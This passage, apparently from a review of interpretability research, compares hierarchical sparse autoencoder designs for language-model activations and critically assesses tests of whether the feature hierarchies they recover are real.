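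Free coefficients also let matching pursuit stop after different numbers of steps. Each additional step reduces the error or leaves it unchanged, so a user can add steps until the reconstruction is good enough. In Costa and colleagues' tests, ordinary top-k autoencoders sometimes reconstructed their inputs less accurately when they used more latents than in training.

### A forest of linked dictionaries

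In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) use feature splitting, which most researchers treat as a defect, to build a hierarchy. They train four autoencoders together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and give most latents in each larger autoencoder one parent in the next smaller one. These links form a collection of trees, or a feature forest.

Each dictionary has its own reconstruction loss and sparsity penalty. An additional loss links each parent p to its set of children C:

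‖f_p(x) − Σ_{c∈C} f_c(x)‖²

Here f is the vector that a latent adds to the reconstruction, its activation times its decoder direction. The loss is small when the children together add roughly what their parent adds. During training, Luo and colleagues also replace a random 5% of the parents' contributions with the sum of their children's. Every 5,000 steps, each latent moves to the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent, because not every feature has to belong to a hierarchy.

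Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so a child in this forest represents a complete concept rather than an offset from its parent. In the toy model, the small dictionary's animal latent would represent a dog as (4, 0, 0), and the larger dictionary's dog latent would represent it as (4, 1, 0), giving a linking loss of 1. The child replaces its parent with a more detailed representation, whereas in Muchane and colleagues' design the child adds detail to the parent's representation.

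Luo and colleagues measured how often a parent fires when its child does. For comparison, they trained the dictionaries independently and linked them afterwards by the same similarity rule:

| Activations | Linked during training | Linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.769 | 0.662 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.800 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 | 0.309 |

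A child that implies its parent should score close to 1. Gemma's scores are well below that, and in Qwen the average child fires without its parent about two-thirds of the time. Joint training raises the score in every row, but the linking loss directly rewards agreement between parents and children, so scores should improve somewhat even if the links are meaningless.

As a check on meaning, another language model was shown texts that activated the latents in 5,000 pairs and asked whether each pair had a parent-child relationship. It answered yes more often for the jointly trained pairs. The model wasn't asked which latent was the parent, so a pair linked in the wrong direction could still count as correct.

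The best examples look like taxonomies. One broad latent for references to time has children for daily and longer timescales, and the daily branch divides into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day. The shape of the trees is harder to interpret, because the chosen dictionary sizes largely determine how much they can branch. Each dictionary is only twice the size of the previous one and a fifth of the latents have no parent, so the average parent has 1.6 children. Luo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that concepts in language models naturally divide into more than two branches, because the agreement between parents and children fell slightly when they allowed at most two children per parent.

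The linked dictionaries reconstruct activations about as well as independent ones. For the largest dictionary, linking changed the variance explained from 0.712 to 0.710 and reduced the absorption score from 0.156 to 0.078. The smallest dictionary showed no such reduction, with absorption scores of 0.017 and 0.012, but it had little absorption to remove.

### One dictionary with an explicit tree

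*Tree SAE* combines the nested loss of a Matryoshka autoencoder with fixed links. It divides one dictionary into two or four layers, and each latent outside the first layer can have a parent in any earlier layer. The encoder sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent fires. If x̂ₜ is the contribution of layer t, the main loss is

Σₗ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ)‖²

The first layer has to reconstruct the activation by itself, the first two layers have to reconstruct it together, and so on. In the toy model, the first layer would hold "animal" and "vehicle", and the second would hold the four offsets.

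A child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. The method therefore reassigns inactive children based on the total error on inputs where each parent fires. It divides each parent's total error by its number of children and chooses the assignment that makes the smallest result as large as possible. Suppose two parents have total errors of 12 and 4, and there are four children to assign. Giving three to the first and one to the second yields an error of 4 per child for both parents, while an even split yields 6 for the first and 2 for the second. The algorithm chooses the first assignment because its smallest value is 4 rather than 2.

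In a test with a four-layer tree, this procedure almost eliminated inactive latents, while 8% of one layer remained inactive without it. Inactive latents are still a bigger problem for this design than for other autoencoders. Halfway through training, the method releases the remaining inactive children from their parents, so some parts of the final dictionary don't belong to the learned hierarchy.

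Because the link between parent and child is forced, every pair passes the implication test, even when the two latents are unrelated. One latent in a trained tree fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its children were more specific time latents, but another fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent also fired weakly on those words, so the political latent satisfied the implication perfectly.

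The paper therefore adds a second condition. It trains a linear probe to detect when the child fires, takes the probe's direction d*, and calculates

min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent)

from the two decoder directions. The score is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the child concept. It correctly gave the political latent a low score.

The raw value of this score can mislead, though. When a child represents only an offset perpendicular to its parent, as in the toy model, the score can't exceed about 0.71. If the probe pointed along the complete dog vector, the correct pair of animal and offset latents would score only 0.24, while an animal latent paired with a dog latent that had absorbed the animal direction would score 0.97. The main comparison partly avoids this problem by using ranks, requiring both latents to be among the five in the dictionary that best match the probe.

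By that measure, the tree autoencoder found many more valid pairs on GPT-2 small than the Matryoshka, matching pursuit and top-k autoencoders did. Its explicit links were slightly more accurate than links inferred from which of its latents fired together. This is useful evidence, but the measure favours the tree autoencoder, because its loss was designed to make both latents contribute to the child concept. On splitting and absorption, the tree and Matryoshka autoencoders performed similarly well, and both did better than top-k. The tree autoencoder also reconstructed activations better than the other two. Sibling latents fired together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that they weren't duplicates.

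### A penalty without a tree

Jin and colleagues reduce absorption without nested dictionaries or parents. Their method, C²R, finds the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to each latent's own and penalises the pair by

ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here zᵢ is the list of latent i's activations across a whole batch of inputs, ‖zᵢ‖ is the length of that list treated as a vector, and ρ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. An ordinary L1 penalty looks at each input separately. Using the whole batch reverses its preference for absorption, as a batch with three unspecified animals and one dog shows:

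| Latents | Sum of activations | ‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖ | ρ² | C²R penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and dog's offset | 17.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal and complete dog, with absorption | 16.1 | 11.1 | 0.94 | 10.4 |

The L1 penalty is lower with absorption, but the batch penalty is much lower without it. The batch lengths alone aren't guaranteed to prevent slight absorption. Jin and colleagues derive a threshold above which more absorption always raises the sum of the two lengths. This threshold depends on how strong the parent is on its own compared with the child's offset, and is about 13% absorption in this example. In their trained autoencoders, 88.1% of 4,555 absorbed pairs were above their thresholds.

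On Jin and colleagues' Gemma benchmark, C²R reduced absorption from 0.191 to 0.066 without making reconstruction worse. They report this as the best absorption score, but the Matryoshka autoencoder has a lower score of 0.036 in the same table. C²R kept directions more distinct, with an average highest similarity of 0.10 between latents, compared with 0.19 for Matryoshka and 0.33 for BatchTopK. This helps separate features, but the method provides no order or links that would show a hierarchy. It may also push apart features that are genuinely similar, which could be a problem for siblings such as dog and cat.

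### Comparing the designs

Two benchmarks, labeled A and B in the table, include more than one of these designs. A is Jin and colleagues' test on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and B is the comparison in *Tree SAE* on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Results on the same benchmark can be compared directly, but all other results can only be compared with the baseline in the same row.

| Design | Explicit links | Benchmark | Reconstruction | Absorption |
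|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | No | A | 0.960, against 0.962 for BatchTopK | 0.036, against 0.191 |
| C²R | No | A | 0.963, against 0.962 for BatchTopK | 0.066, against 0.191 |
| Matryoshka | No | B | Worse than Tree SAE | Better than top-k |
| Tree SAE | Yes | B | Better than Matryoshka and top-k | Similar to Matryoshka |
| Matching pursuit | No | B | Best of the four | Worst of the four |
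| Muchane and colleagues | Yes | Own test, Gemma 2-2B, layer 20 | Better than top-k, but with more active latents | Lower than top-k |
| Feature forest, largest dictionary | Yes | Own test, Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.710 of variance, against 0.712 for independent dictionaries | 0.078, against 0.156 |

Results on Benchmark B suggest that the nested loss affects absorption more than the tree does. The Matryoshka and tree autoencoders share that loss and have similar absorption, although only the tree autoencoder ties children to parents. Matching pursuit works in successive steps but doesn't require its early choices to be broad, and it has the most absorption. Training the tree autoencoder with its parent-child links but without the earlier layers' errors in its loss would test this explanation.

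All the absorption results come from the first-letter task, so they show how well a design preserves a latent for a feature such as "begins with S". A concept such as "animal" could behave differently, because its size relative to its children's offsets affects both how much a nested loss protects its latent and how much hedging occurs.

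## Tests of whether the recovered hierarchies are real

An autoencoder that gives every child latent a parent will output a tree even if its training data are pure noise. Evidence of a real hierarchy therefore has to come from a property that neither the architecture nor the training loss guarantees. The implication test can't provide this evidence for the code prefixes of an RQAE, or for any autoencoder that switches a child off whenever its parent is off, because these are built to pass it. Nested firing can be evidence in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which isn't built to produce it.

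### Seven requirements

Most papers on hierarchical autoencoders use their own measure of success. Grandien and colleagues instead drew up seven requirements from research on taxonomies and sparse autoencoders. Each has a score that doesn't need a labelled hierarchy:

| Requirement | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A latent matches a concept that people can recognise | Average similarity of the inputs that activate the latent |
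| Hierarchical abstractness | A child is narrower than its parent | Share of pairs in which the child's inputs are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | Children of one parent are related | Average similarity between the siblings' typical inputs |
| Activation implication | A parent fires whenever its child does | Share of the child's inputs on which the parent fires |
| Activation dominance | A parent usually fires at least as strongly as its child | Share of their joint inputs on which it does |
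| Frequent refinement | An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's inputs on which at least one child fires |
| Conditional correlation | A parent fires more strongly when its children do | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

Conditional correlation can detect a problem that the implication score misses. Suppose a dog's activation is f₁ + s·f₂, where f₁ is the animal direction, f₂ is dog's offset and s is the offset's strength. If absorption has partly suppressed the animal latent on dogs, its encoder direction might be f₁ − 0.5f₂, so it fires at 1 − 0.5s. For s = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, it fires at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The implication score is perfect because the animal latent fires on every dog, but the rank correlation is −1 because it fires more weakly as s increases. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption.

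Activation dominance is a more doubtful requirement. If the toy model's dog were at (1, 4, 0) instead of (4, 1, 0), the animal latent would fire at 1 and the latent for dog's offset at 4. The pair would fail this requirement even though the concepts nest exactly, because the score also depends on how much of the activation each concept accounts for.

### How current autoencoders score

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of autoencoder on image embeddings, each with about 6,144 latents. The embeddings came from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Only Muchane and colleagues' design has explicit links between parent and child latents, so the researchers inferred links for the other five from activations on 500,000 images. They linked a parent to a child if at least 90% of the child's total activation fell on images where the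 parent was also active. They removed very small groups and parents with implausibly many children, then scored the graph on another 500,000 images.

The results for CLIP were:

| Autoencoder | Latents in the graph | Latents at the third level or below | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 2,120 | 80 | Children were narrower than parents and siblings were similar, but parent and child strengths matched poorly |
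| Separate groups of latents with their own sparsity penalties | 974 | 3 | No better than top-k |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 2 | Abstractness near chance |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 | Specific latents fired with their parents more often and more consistently |
| Muchane and colleagues' design | 6,137 | 0 | Consistent firing by design, but abstractness near zero |
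| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | No usable links |

The ordinary autoencoder's result is the best evidence here that the hierarchies are real, since nothing in its training favours a hierarchy. But its high sibling similarity partly follows from the linking rule. If nearly all the images for several children also activate one parent, those images will resemble each other as much as the parent's images do. Abstractness depends less on the linking rule, because a random subset of a parent's images would be more alike than the full set only about half the time.

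Muchane and colleagues' design scored near zero on abstractness, where random links would score 0.5. The low score points to poor child latents rather than a hierarchy learned upside down. Many of the child latents fired on images with nothing obvious in common, and a meaningless latent can score the same as a very general one. The measure itself is probably not at fault, because Grandien and colleagues got 0.94 when they applied it to ImageNet, an image collection with a known class hierarchy. The design may do better on text, where Muchane and colleagues reported many coherent groups.

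The Matryoshka autoencoder with nested sparsity levels produced the deepest graph, but some of its depth may come from duplicate latents. For about 1,700 of its latents, the closest sibling fired on more than half of the images that activated either one. Latents at the second level were also clearly more specific than those at the top, but lower levels differed little in specificity.

A single score can be misleading. Using matching pursuit with a different linking rule, Grandien and colleagues obtained a graph of 504 latents that scored 0.94 on activation dominance but only 0.12 on implication and 0.03 on abstractness, so it was not a hierarchy in any useful sense.

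They also found that the graphs had similar sizes across three training runs, and concluded that the learned structures weren't sensitive to training. But two graphs of the same size can contain completely different links. Matching the latents of two runs and counting the links that recur would be a better test of stability.

All of these scores come from images, which is their main limitation. Grandien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images, but they recorded activations only at the image positions and gave the model no text. The graphs followed similar trends. Text could still give different results, because a token's activation also encodes its grammatical role and position in the sentence. One CLIP graph put swimming pools and billiards under a single parent, apparently because captions use the word "pool" for both.

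### Dictionaries of different sizes

A hierarchy of latents can be no more stable than the latents in it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a unique and complete list of indivisible features. It compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

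Their method, called stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. For example, a small dictionary with an animal latent might reconstruct the toy model's dog, (4, 1, 0), as (4, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a complete dog latent gives (8, 1, 0), with an error of 16, because the animal direction now counts twice. The dog latent has to replace the animal latent instead. A latent for a property that the small dictionary lacks, such as "plural", would reduce the error when added.

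Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues divided the latents into two groups by cosine similarity. If a latent's direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary, they treated it as novel and added it. They treated the others as finer versions of existing latents and replaced the existing ones with them in groups. Both steps reduced the error on average, and repeating them expanded the dictionary from 768 latents to 12,288.

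Larger dictionaries therefore contain latents that carry new information as well as finer versions of old latents. A method that requires every latent in a large dictionary to have a parent in a smaller one will give some of the new latents false parents. Luo and colleagues' feature forest avoids this by leaving a fifth of the latents in each larger dictionary without parents, but that share is a fixed setting. Stitching could estimate the share from the data.

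However, it can't supply the links between parent and child latents. A latent for dog's offset, (0, 1, 0), is perpendicular to the animal latent, so the cosine rule would classify it as novel, and adding it would reduce the error from 1 to 0. But a hierarchy should place this latent under "animal" as a child.

### Composition is not nesting

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this can happen using an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger one can give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement even though colour and shape are independent.

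They looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE represents each latent's direction as a sum of a few more basic directions. For example, it broke down a latent for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many of the basic directions resembled latents from smaller dictionaries, so at least some latents in large dictionaries can be broken down further.

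This is evidence of composition, which means that a vector combines several parts. The parts need not be parent concepts. A vector for Einstein could combine "scientist," a category he belongs to, with "Germany," which is only associated with him.

Even when every part is a category, the decomposition doesn't establish a taxonomy. Under the implication test, "blue square" is a child of both "blue" and "square", but so is any combination of two properties a child of each, however unrelated they are. The complete dog vector also has two parts, the animal vector and dog's offset, but dog's offset never appears without "animal", whereas "blue" and "square" each appear without the other. Finding this difference requires checking when the parts occur in activations, because decoder directions alone don't contain that information.

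### Interpretable latents in random transformers

Researchers often rely on automated descriptions to judge what latents mean. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much a good description shows. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

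- The ordinary trained model.
- The model as it was before any training.
- A model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- A model with random weights except for the trained vectors for its vocabulary.
- A control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that "dog" never had a consistent input.

Another language model described each of 100 latents per autoencoder, then used the description to judge which marked tokens had activated that latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored near chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. Reconstruction scores for the two versions were often similar too.

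Random weights can preserve information about the input. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse features. An autoencoder can therefore still find a latent for a feature such as "dog". Heap and colleagues' toy experiments suggest that small nonlinear networks can also preserve or increase this sparse structure, but they don't establish which of these effects explains the transformer results.

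Training did change what the latents responded to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cow" has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not show this increase. But high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, because the meaningless control also had consistently high entropy.

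The result from Heap and colleagues weakens any evidence that consists of well-described latents, although they did not test hierarchies. Even a random transformer, which has learned nothing from training, might produce links that appear valid. Attention mixes in some information about earlier tokens, so an autoencoder could learn one latent for "York" and another for "York" after "New". Whenever the second was active, the first would be too, and a language model might well classify "New York" as the more specific concept.

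Researchers should therefore run the same hierarchy tests on random transformers. Links that appear with completely random weights could come from the text and the architecture alone. Links that appear only when a random transformer keeps the trained vocabulary vectors could come from those vectors, whose hierarchical geometry may come from word co-occurrence. Links that appear only in the fully trained model would be much better evidence that its layers had learned the hierarchy.

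### Concepts with several parents

A piano is both a string instrument and a keyboard instrument. Neither category contains the other, since a violin has no keyboard and a pipe organ has no strings. A tree allows each concept only one parent, so it has to leave out the piano's link to one of these categories.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, propose an autoencoder called AG-SAE, in which a latent can have no parents, one parent or several. It judges each set of parents as a whole, with four conditions:

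1. All the parents fire on a large enough share of the child's inputs.
2. The parents' contributions to the reconstruction add up to something close to the child's contribution.
3. The set matches the child better, by a fixed margin, than any smaller subset or any other candidate set of the same size.
4. Adding the child to the parents still improves the reconstruction, so the child isn't just a copy.

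The score for the second condition is

S = 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²

where z is a latent's activation, d is its decoder direction, c is the child, the sum runs over the parents p, and E is the average over inputs on which the child fires. Having no parents scores 0. Suppose the string latent contributes (1, 0, 0), the keyboard latent (0, 1, 0) and the piano latent (1, 1, 0.5). Both parents together score 1 − 0.25/2.25, or about 0.89, while either one alone scores 0.44. The method would therefore prefer the complete pair.

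After choosing the links, AG-SAE uses them in training. It moves parent directions out of child latents to reduce absorption, adds latents where consistent errors remain, and then chooses all the links again. AG-SAE does not allow the links to form a loop.

The linking rule depends on child latents repeating some of their parents' directions, but the absorption step removes this repetition. If the piano latent contained only its own offset, (0, 0, 0.5), the score for its true parents would be 1 − 2.25/0.25 = −8. The method would then give it no parents, even if it fired only when both of them did.

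### Results for graphs

Shen and colleagues first tested AG-SAE on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two. It recovered every feature and every set of parents. It also rejected 32 false candidates, including grandparents, correlated features and incomplete sets of parents. An ordinary autoencoder recovered all 24 features too, so recovering the features doesn't guarantee recovering the links between them. The test was fairly easy because there were as many dimensions as features, so superposition wasn't needed, and because children appeared only when all their parents did, as the method assumes.

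In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, about 65% of the 30,720 latents had no links. Of the 7,091 with parents, 23.6% had more than one parent. Shen and colleagues found a share of 24.8% with biomedical text and 32.8% in a Qwen model with a larger dictionary. If the links are right, a tree, which allows each latent only one parent, would leave out some of the parents of roughly a quarter to a third of these latents.

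They checked samples of links in three ways. They tested whether the parents predict the child's contribution on new text ("predictive validity") and whether the child improves the reconstruction beyond its parents ("non-redundancy"). For "semantic validity", a language model judged the relation from descriptions of the latents, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Semantic validity, one parent | Semantic validity, several parents | Passed all three checks |
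|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 76.9% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary SAE, linked afterwards | 69.1% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| Luo and colleagues' forest | 56.9% | Not possible | 51.1% |
| Matryoshka, linked afterwards as a graph | 30.4% | 35.0% | 25.4% |
| *Tree SAE* | 23.3% | Not possible | 18.8% |

The last column exaggerates AG-SAE's advantage because predictive validity and non-redundancy closely resemble the conditions used to train it. Semantic validity is more independent of training, and AG-SAE leads the ordinary autoencoder on that measure by 7.8 percentage points with one parent and 16.8 with several. Scores for randomly paired latents would show how readily the language model accepts a relation.

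The ordinary autoencoder also had more meaningful links than the three existing designs in the table. This agrees with Grandien and colleagues' results on images, where the ordinary autoencoder had good abstractness and sibling similarity. Building a hierarchy into training has not reliably made the links more meaningful. The tree autoencoder's low score is surprising because it did well in its developers' own tests. But the two comparisons used different models and different definitions of a valid pair, so a ranking from one test may not hold in another.

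Shen and colleagues' main example is a latent that fires on references to an appellant, the person who appeals a court's decision. Its three parents fire on appeals-court language, forms of the word "appeal" and parties to a lawsuit. All three parents were active together on 448 tokens in the test sample, and the child fired on 442 of these. The child fired on 484 tokens in total. Together, the parents' contributions fitted the child's with a score of 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best single parent.

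This is good evidence that all three parents matter, but the child looks more like a combination of features, such as "blue square", than a kind of thing, such as "dog". The child is nearly the same as the overlap of its parents, and one parent depends on the form of a word, including non-legal uses of "appeal". The graph may therefore show how latents combine as much as which concepts are kinds of others.

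### Cycles

Some structures don't fit a hierarchy even when a latent can have several parents. Engels and colleagues (2024) found a group of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of the names of the days form a cycle. "Day of the week" can be the parent of all seven days, but parent links can't show that Sunday is next to Monday. Making each day the parent of the next would make Monday broader than itself, and AG-SAE doesn't allow such loops.

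A residual quantizer would have to cut the cycle somewhere. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle and the first codebook has two entries, the lowest error comes from grouping three neighbouring days together and the other four together. There are seven equally good ways to do this, and Sunday and Monday share a code in only some of them. Someone who saw only one result could mistake an arbitrary cut for a category such as "weekend". Repeating the training would expose the problem, because the cut should move between runs.

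### Causal tests

The strongest test of a parent-child link is to edit the latents and see how the model's behaviour changes. If "animal" is a real parent, removing it should change how the model handles dogs, cats and every other kind of animal. Removing "dog" should change how the model handles dogs but not cats, and the model should still recognise a dog as an animal.

Shen and colleagues intervened on latents, but not on the links in their graph. They used linear probes to find the leading latent for each first letter, then added or removed it in 416 prompts. Adding AG-SAE's latents raised the correct letter's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, by an average of 4.79, compared with 4.22 for the ordinary autoencoder's latents. Removing the latents lowered the logit by 3.91 and 3.23 respectively, while random directions and unrelated latents changed it by at most 0.14.

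A letter is a parent of the words that begin with it, so this experiment tests whether a parent latent affects the model's answers. But the leading latents were active in only 85.1% of cases, and removing an inactive latent does nothing. The average effect can therefore be large even though the parent latent is inactive for some of its children. The experiment also didn't remove any child latents.

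The toy model shows why both kinds of removal matter. Its dog activation is (4, 1, 0), and the result of each edit depends on whether the dog latent has absorbed the animal direction:

| Edit | Separate latents for animal and dog's offset | Dog latent has absorbed "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the animal latent | (0, 1, 0), no longer an animal | (4, 1, 0), no change |
| Remove the dog latent | (4, 0, 0), still an animal | (0, 0, 0), no longer an animal |

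Checking only the siblings would miss the absorption. The dog latent doesn't fire on cats whether or not it has absorbed the animal feature, so removing it doesn't affect the cats. It is more informative to check whether the dog is still represented as an animal after the removal.

Several earlier experiments cover part of this test. When Chanin and colleagues removed the latent for "short", the model's preference for the letter S also fell, which is the bottom-right result in the table. Both Park and colleagues and Sakata and colleagues edited directions they had built from labels, and the editing results in *HiPACE* couldn't be used to distinguish parent directions from child directions. None of these experiments removed a learned parent and each of its learned children in turn and measured the effect of each removal on the whole family.

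Such a test could use facts at both levels. Removing the animal latent should make the model worse at facts that hold for all animals, such as that they breathe, whichever animal the prompt mentions. Removing the dog latent should make it worse at questions about barking, but it should still answer correctly that dogs breathe. The test would also need controls, because removing the animal direction erases most of the toy dog's activation, and so large a change to a real activation could damage the model's answers in general. One control is to ask unrelated questions about the same words, such as how to spell them. Another is to remove an unrelated latent of similar size.

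### What each kind of test can establish

The tests differ in how much a pass can show about a trained model. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Test | What a pass establishes | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Implication in a design that enforces it | Nothing about the model | Any data, including noise |
| Recovery of an artificial hierarchy | The method works when its assumptions hold | Artificial data that suit the method |
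| Convincing descriptions and examples | The latents respond to recognisable patterns | Patterns that a random transformer preserves |
| Implication and abstractness in a design that enforces neither | The latents form nested groups, from broad to narrow | Combinations of independent properties |
| Agreement with an independent taxonomy, better than shuffled labels and random transformers | Training produced activations that reflect the taxonomy | Word co-occurrence, without any use by the model |
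| Removing parents and children, with controls | The model uses the parent's and child's information in the way the hierarchy predicts | Side effects that the controls miss |

Failing a test can be informative even when passing it is not. For example, if a supposed parent is inactive on half of its child's inputs, there is little point in running a compute-intensive causal test on that link. If a tree passes the tests that need less compute, the most useful next step is to retrain with other random seeds and dictionary sizes, then run causal tests on the links that reappear.
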